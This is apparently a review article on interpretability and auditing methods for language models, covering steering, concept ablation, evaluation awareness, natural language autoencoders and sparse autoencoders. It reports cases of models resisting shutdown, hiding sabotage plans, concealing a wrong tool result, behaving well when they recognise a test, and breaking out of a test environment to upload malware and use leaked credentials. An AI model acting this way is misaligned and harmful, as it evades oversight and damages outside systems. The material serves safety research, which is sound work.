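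Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, checked for side effects with MMLU. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, and coherence didn't fall, so neither measure would have revealed the changes in refusals. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

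Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative to preventative steering that requires no access to activations. The developer adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents this simplicity as the method's main advantage over preventative steering. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from realistic training at Anthropic, where the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%.

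But inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers. Riché and colleagues found that the bad behaviour could return when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, even if that prompt read "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". The method also depends on the model following the instruction during training. In three experiments with traits that prompts couldn't reliably produce, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of them. Samyani compared the two methods in four other fine-tuning settings and also found that each had advantages.

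### Concept-ablation fine-tuning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its best-rated customer service conversations to teach it to be helpful, but the answers in them also flatter customers. The company has no examples without flattery to use instead. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 for such cases. CAFT stops the model from using the unwanted concept during training, whereas preventative steering supplies it.

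The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its activations have changed. Principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder then breaks these changes into candidate directions. A person or a language model reads the text that activates each direction most strongly and picks out those that represent flattery. The developer then trains the original model again and removes these directions from its activations throughout:

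h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If the only unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation h is (5, 5), then h has a component of 7 in that direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction. Since the model can't use the direction to predict the answers during training, it has to learn to rely on something else, ideally helpfulness. The developer stops removing the directions once training ends.

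CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The paper also emphasises the work CAFT requires, since someone has to interpret the directions again for every model. It recommends stopping training early as a simpler remedy that works even without access to a model's internals.

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each experiment paired a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it shouldn't, such as giving harmful advice. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between teaching the first trait and preventing the second than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

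The comparison may understate what CAFT can do. Riché and colleagues found the directions using data other than their training data, and a language model chose which ones to remove. In four experiments, they also picked the best of several versions of preventative steering and inoculation prompting, but they didn't do this for CAFT. Their own method, which uses a small set of trained weights in place of a steering vector, suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering, but the uncertainty was too large to establish how much better it was.

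### Does steering explain anything?

A developer who subtracts a flattery vector still doesn't know why the model flatters. If the cause is training that rewarded users' approval, subtracting the vector doesn't remove it, and the model may flatter again where the vector works poorly. Similarly, researchers had shown that preventative steering and inoculation prompting could be effective well before Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out to learn how preventative steering works and whether inoculation prompting does the same thing.

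Defenders of steering can reply that an intervention tests a hypothesis in a way that observation can't. A latent that is active on posts about baseball might represent baseball or something that merely accompanies it. If turning up the latent makes the model write about baseball, the first explanation becomes more likely. Jørgensen and Hansen check their labels this way. Interventions can also count against a label, as when Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector affected refusals more than hallucination.

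This reply is right about what a direction can cause, but less convincing about how the model normally works. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering and prompting for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B. At the layer where they added a constant vector, steering made the activations less like those of the prompted model. Later layers partly corrected this. The vector can therefore make a model sycophantic through a process the model wouldn't otherwise use, much as editing a layer can change a fact that the model doesn't store there.

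Better experiments can narrow down why an intervention changes a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends using an explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then checking the prediction. Researchers also need controls. When Riché and colleagues replaced their trained weights with random ones of the same size, the random weights had almost no effect. Weights trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait in several experiments, though less than the correct weights did. Without that second control, they might have credited the whole effect to targeting the right trait.

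## Auditing models and explaining misbehaviour

A probe or a steering vector helps a developer who already knows which behaviour to worry about, but auditors often don't. They examine a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually before its release, and try to find the cause of anything they discover. They might start with a vague suspicion and read the model's answers and written reasoning, then look at its activations. They might change those activations to test an explanation, and try to confirm it with a different method. Researchers call a method black-box if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including written reasoning, and white-box if it reads or changes the internals.

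### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release.

As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more and more often that it was being tested. One test used 100 artificial scenarios (honeypots) that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none, whereas the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. Sonnet 4.5 may have been better behaved, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the tests (evaluation awareness). Discarding the transcripts that mention testing wouldn't settle this, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

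The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early snapshot, saved during training, with the final version. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had grown. On tests for misbehaviour, the top ten included latents labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so these latents weren't just responding to the model's own remarks about testing.

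Another comparison used the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens:

amplified score = final + α × (final − earlier)

If the final version scores "test" at 2 and the earlier one scores it at 1, an α of 1 gives an amplified score of 3. Text generated from the amplified scores exaggerates whatever changed between the two versions. In this case, the text mentioned testing more frequently, and often earlier in the answer.

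To test whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model against it with 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention testing less on the honeypots. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of cases and at most in 8% to 9%.

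| Test | Mentioned testing | Misbehaved without steering | Highest rate with steering | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats the original 0% as a measurement of evaluation awareness, not alignment. Anthropic concludes only that awareness explains part of the improvement over earlier models. The table fits Anthropic's reading better, since even the most effective steering left Sonnet 4.5 behaving better than Sonnet 4. But steering may not have removed all the model's awareness, so the remaining gap could still overstate the improvement.

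### Did the steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

To test whether strong steering in any direction would make the model misbehave, Anthropic's researchers steered with ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the ones they had selected. The random latents somewhat reduced mentions of testing, but none produced misbehaviour on the honeypots.

This is good evidence that the direction matters, but the researchers matched the strength only for the SAE latents. The four vectors from pairs of prompts had different lengths, and according to the DeepMind team, the method that worked best used one of these vectors. The best-known result may therefore lack a control of equal strength.

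As the DeepMind team warned, a direction can also carry concepts related to good or bad behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely here because the prompt pairs mention neither, but can't rule it out. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might also make a model more trusting in general and so more willing to follow a harmful instruction, whether or not it suspects a test. That would fit the audit's finding that the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios instead of pursuing harmful goals of its own.

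Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been carrying out every available action without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning may have got worse.

Anthropic repeated the experiment in 50 longer conversations run by an automated auditor, and several of the vectors again increased misbehaviour, so the effect isn't limited to one set of prompts. Side effects of the intervention could still explain the increase, because the researchers used the same kind of intervention. A more independent check would leave the activations alone and make the scenarios more convincing. If the model then misbehaved at a similar rate, evaluation awareness would be a much more likely explanation.

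The audit gives good reason to distrust the 0% result. The 8% is the highest of 14 results on artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

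### Auditing games

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to check an audit against, so researchers practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. A well-known one is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues built in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

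Researchers who didn't know about this training then tried to discover the model's hidden objective. To succeed, they had to find not just that the model puts chocolate in recipes, but that it does this and dozens of other odd things because it believes reward models score them highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier versions of the game "crucially relied" on access to the training data, since an auditor can search the data and find the Oxford study. AI agents could win with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents but failed with one trained on other text, so the SAE may have helped partly by letting them search the training data indirectly. That wouldn't help if no document explained the flaw.

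AI agents can repeat the auditing game many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. This rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations, because separate agents notice different clues.

Some auditing games can be won without any of these tools. Anthropic later ran one with three models trained as saboteurs and two harmless ones. In one transcript, a model wrote that it was "explicitly designed to sabotage Anthropic's operations" and then considered whether refusing an unauthorised request would earn it more autonomy for sabotage later. Anyone reading that reasoning could identify the saboteur. White-box tools matter more for models that don't write down such plans.

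### Translating activations into text

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active latents, which the auditor still has to interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers save an activation, h, from one layer.
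2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation, ĥ.

Both copies learn to make ĥ as close to h as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor get closer to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

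FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The loss does not require the explanation to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This training produces an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning begins. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from where it started.

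Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the summaries also passed on to the verbaliser Opus 4.5's guesses about how language models think, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

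### What NLAs added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, long before the model began its answer. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

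This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from weak clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the NLA cases because people could check the hypothesis against evidence outside the model. The finding also gave the developer something to fix.

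In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on its own answer. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE latents affect an output. The graphs support the conclusion that the model calculated the answer in advance, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it intended to deceive anyone.

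NLAs also found signs of evaluation awareness that the model hadn't stated. In one blackmail test, an explanation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model never mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a destructive coding test, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

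Nobody can check these rates against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rates moved as expected. The rates rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. On all 11 tests that they rewrote with more realistic prompts, the rates fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

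The rates are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers examined 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation showed awareness. If explanations mentioned testing by mistake 0.1% of the time, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count even if the model never suspected anything. The method can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test as a whole, it found less than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

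### How much of the text is invented

The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it can write something plausible that isn't in the activation. It often makes false claims about the text the original model was given, and these didn't become rarer as training continued. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. The explanations got the general theme right more often than the details.

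The researchers found that true claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more. Both patterns are only rough guides to whether a claim is true, and the researchers established them only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors mostly care about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and nobody knows whether the patterns hold for those. A claim might recur because the verbaliser keeps making the same mistake.

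Intervening provides better evidence. In a small experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering vector, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edited words didn't specify which number to choose, so the explanation had probably captured something that influenced the choice. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

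NLAs also did better than other tools in the auditing game. Agents without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but agents with an NLA still failed most of the time.

The choice of layer also made the game easier. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a latent for biases in reward models. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the individual biases but not the motivation behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the Oxford documents, ordinary searching worked well and an NLA added nothing.

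The compute that NLAs need also limits their use. The NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 data-centre processors. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and real audits often involve longer ones.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the user is a native English speaker. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, about 600,000 of these asked for words before or after the activation's position in the text, 300,000 involved recovering a system prompt, and only 60,000 were ordinary questions and answers. Predicting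 nearby words needs no hand-labelled data, so Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* compares this training to a chatbot's pretraining.

The best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods on four tasks and were the best method of any kind on three, according to MATS, a research training programme that Karvonen took part in. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports much less success with the publicly released oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when pressed for details, the oracles confidently made things up. Many apparent successes may have come from paraphrasing the text near the activation, since most of the training rewards the oracles for doing something similar.

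The question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle might answer yes because that sounds plausible. An NLA gets no such hint, so it is stronger evidence if its explanation mentions Russian. The auditor also wouldn't have thought to ask about Russian before seeing the NLA's explanations. But an oracle is more convenient for checking a specific hypothesis.

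### White-box tools against better prompting

For a broader comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

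| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

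The three best tools were all black-box. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, run them and return the results. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so their success came largely from trying more prompts, which a developer can do without understanding the model's internals.

White-box tools helped the agent with some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess, its success rate rose from 40.2% without a tool to 46.9% averaged across five white-box tools. The rate hardly changed on models trained on conversations. On models given the stronger training not to confess, tools that had helped with easier models often made the agent less successful. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, while SAEs helped little on any kind of model.

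These results also make the NLA's success in the earlier game less conclusive, because that model had learned about its supposed biases from documents. A model that learned to misbehave through ordinary training might be harder to audit.

The agent may have been part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent hardly used a tool, sometimes it couldn't separate the evidence from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable auditor might get more from the white-box tools, though it might also get more from the black-box ones. The benchmark didn't include NLAs, which appeared three months later.

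### Explaining behaviour that people have already seen

Sometimes the misbehaviour is obvious and only the cause is unclear. In 2025, several leading models resisted being shut down before finishing a task, and some disabled the shutdown script in 89% of runs, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

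The team didn't need white-box evidence in this case. They formed a hypothesis by reading the model's reasoning and tested it with a small change to the prompt. Confusion about the instructions is enough to explain the observed behaviour. The result doesn't rule out that Gemini has a weak tendency towards self-preservation, since a model with one might also obey a clear instruction.

OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment relied much more on the model's internals. It used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on a narrow kind of bad answer. One latent that became more active after this training typically responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced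 them.

Here, white-box evidence supported an explanation that the outputs alone didn't establish, which is that the models seemed to have learned to act like a certain kind of character, not just to give bad answers on one subject. The latent could also serve as a warning sign during later training. Repairing the models didn't require it, though, because fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored their behaviour. As with other steering experiments, the intervention shows that the direction can cause misalignment, but not that it is the only cause.

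### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

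Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, and Anthropic at first took this as evidence of what the model believed. By the end of August, the company was less sure, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it was using interpretability, among other methods, to find out whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements.

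Black-box experiments provided most of the new evidence. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly done so for about 1%. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added signs of a real network just before the model settled on the PyPI plan, the share of continuations in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when a message told it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.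 Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. The model's statements about being in a simulation were therefore a poor guide to its actions.

The white-box evidence supported the same conclusion but was much weaker. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, but for 44 of these (19%), NLA explanations indicated that it was real. Another tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a particular word. Activations associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences that didn't.

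Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it didn't write down, but a simpler possible explanation of the NLA result is that the NLA's verbaliser worked out from information in the activation that the systems were real, even if Mythos 5 had not. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it studies, and copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised that the systems were real when they saw the evidence on its own.

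NLA explanations of the model's answers to later questions have a similar problem. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless and the environment simulated, the explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may just have been describing the text.

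The assessment included a control for this when it examined a different model, an internal one that had broken into several companies' systems. When asked whether it would proceed if its target were real, this model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but it carried on with its task in 210 of those 225. The NLA found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference may be weak evidence, because only 15 of the 225 answers are left to compare with the 210. If the control consisted of just those 15, it would show no signs about half the time even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

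Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting these. Yet the written reasoning could mislead both people and monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when it could see only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results.

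## Which methods keep working on the largest models

Researchers developed most interpretability methods on models far smaller than Mythos 5, so people often ask whether a method "scales". They may mean whether it runs on a large model, whether it is as informative there, or whether a finding from a small model also holds in a large one. These questions can have different answers. For example, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 in 2024, but it left much of GPT-4 unexplained.

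| Method | Runs on large models? | As informative there? | Do findings from small models hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Yes, but each takes hours of human work | For some short prompts | Partly, and some abilities exist only in large models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, usually on one or a few layers | Less so, unless the dictionary grows too | The recipe carries over, but each model needs its own dictionary |
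| Neurons | Yes, on open models | Labels seem about as clear, but more neurons matter for each token | Disputed |
| Probes | Yes, in deployed products | Yes, for properties with labelled examples | The recipe carries over, but each model needs its own probe |

### Activation patching in Chinchilla

By 2023, researchers had worked out a few circuits in detail, but in small models such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to learn how it picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question.

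One of their main techniques was activation patching. Take two questions with different right answers, say B and D. The researchers run the model on both and save its activations. Then they run the first question again, but replace one component's output with its saved output from the second question. If the score for D rises, that component carries information about which answer is right:

total effect = score for D with the component replaced − score for D in the original run

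A component's total effect includes its effects through later components. Its direct effect on the answer is easier to compute, because the model's final scores are nearly a sum of what every component has added to the residual stream. One run is therefore enough to compute the direct effects of all 5,120 attention heads in Chinchilla, without patching each head separately.

Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 layers of neurons) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. An earlier head had a large total effect because it supplied these heads with information about the right answer's text.

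The tools found a sensible circuit in Chinchilla, a large model, but the explanation of what the heads compute was less successful. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads pick out "the nth item in a list", which should work whatever the items' labels are. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The study also didn't cover how Chinchilla determines the right answer, and it included only six subjects, all ones in which the model did particularly well.

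Nobody could have found this circuit by studying a smaller version of the model. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68% for the large model. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the smaller model did poorly because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because they are inherently hard for a small network.

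Patching can mislead when a network compensates for the change, which researchers call self-repair or backup behaviour. Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's score, and head B adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Disabling A lowers the score by only 1, so A seems to hardly matter. Disabling B alone changes nothing. The full effect of 3 appears only when both are disabled, and checking every pair of heads and layers of neurons in Chinchilla would mean testing about 13.5 million pairs. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that backup behaviour distorted some of their results.

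### Attribution graphs

Two years later, Anthropic's team tried to trace whole chains of computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs, which they build as follows:

1. Train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using latents that are easier to interpret. An SAE rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the neurons' input and predicts their output. The one for Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers.
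2. Run both networks on a prompt, and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the next token.
4. Remove the weak connections, and group related latents by hand.
5. Turn groups of latents up or down in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar method, gives the formula for a connection from s to t:

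contribution = (activity of s) × (effect on t of one unit of s)

To calculate that effect, researchers freeze everything nonlinear in the network, including the attention patterns, at its value for this prompt, so that contributions add up. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose the "Texas" latents have an activity of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to "say Austin", for a contribution of 2. If "say a capital" contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.8, the total is 4, and the error node's share, a fifth, is unexplained.

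In the real experiment, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. An experienced person can usually understand a graph's overall picture in one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the time at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words.

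A success rate of a quarter is respectable for a scientist looking for interesting mechanisms, but poor for an auditor who needs to understand a particular answer. Failures are also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked latents for those words. They therefore say that using their method and finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

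Researchers have since worked on some of the weaknesses. Because a graph copies the model's attention patterns, it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic published a way to add this information in July 2025. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping latents automatically, which would save much of the human labour but wouldn't help with the computation that falls into the error nodes.

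The Haiku study also includes a finding that changes with scale. Haiku uses some of the same latents for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese, and the proportion of its latents shared between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. Someone who studied only the smaller model would have found the sharing but underestimated how much of it there is in Haiku.

### How much a dictionary leaves out

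In less than a year, researchers went from training sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model to training them on commercial models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported training them on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) described OpenAI's work on GPT-4. The table compares the largest dictionary from each project. A dead latent is a latent that is never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

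| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead latents | 65% | 7% |
| Layer | Middle | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Reconstruction | At least 65% of the variation | Predictions as good as a model trained with 10% of the compute |

Sonnet's dictionary had only about 12 million working latents. Some were impressively general. The researchers had trained the dictionary only on text, yet its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge. Another latent was active on both insecure code and abstract discussions of security flaws.

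To get the GPT-4 figure, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, and estimated how much training compute a model with equally poor predictions would have needed. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the drop in performance with the drop from setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero makes the predictions so much worse that even a bad reconstruction scores well.

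The 10% figure suggests that the dictionary misses much of what separates GPT-4 from weaker models, as sceptics had warned, though it doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's concepts. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) adds that tracing circuits requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could make the loss worse.

Larger dictionaries help, but the compute needed to train them rises quickly. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to finish training a GPT-4 dictionary with n latents grows roughly as n^0.65. The compute per token is roughly proportional to n, so the total grows as about n^1.65, and ten times as many latents would need about 45 times as much compute. Larger models also needed more latents to reach the same error, so a dictionary of fixed size becomes less informative as models grow.

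Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every concept in Sonnet. They expected that finding them all, at every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and called this untenable without better algorithms.

An auditor looking for leads can still benefit from an incomplete dictionary, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A dictionary also needs to be trained only once, and finding a relevant latent may then take only one or a few prompts. Templeton and colleagues compared some latents with directions they got by subtracting activations on the same few examples. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, though they might have done much better with hundreds of examples.

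### Was superposition a mistake?

The case for sparse autoencoders depends heavily on superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction would overlap with the others by −0.5, so activating one concept would disturb the other two. The disturbance shrinks with more dimensions, because two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. A network could therefore store far more than 10,000 concepts in 10,000 dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time.

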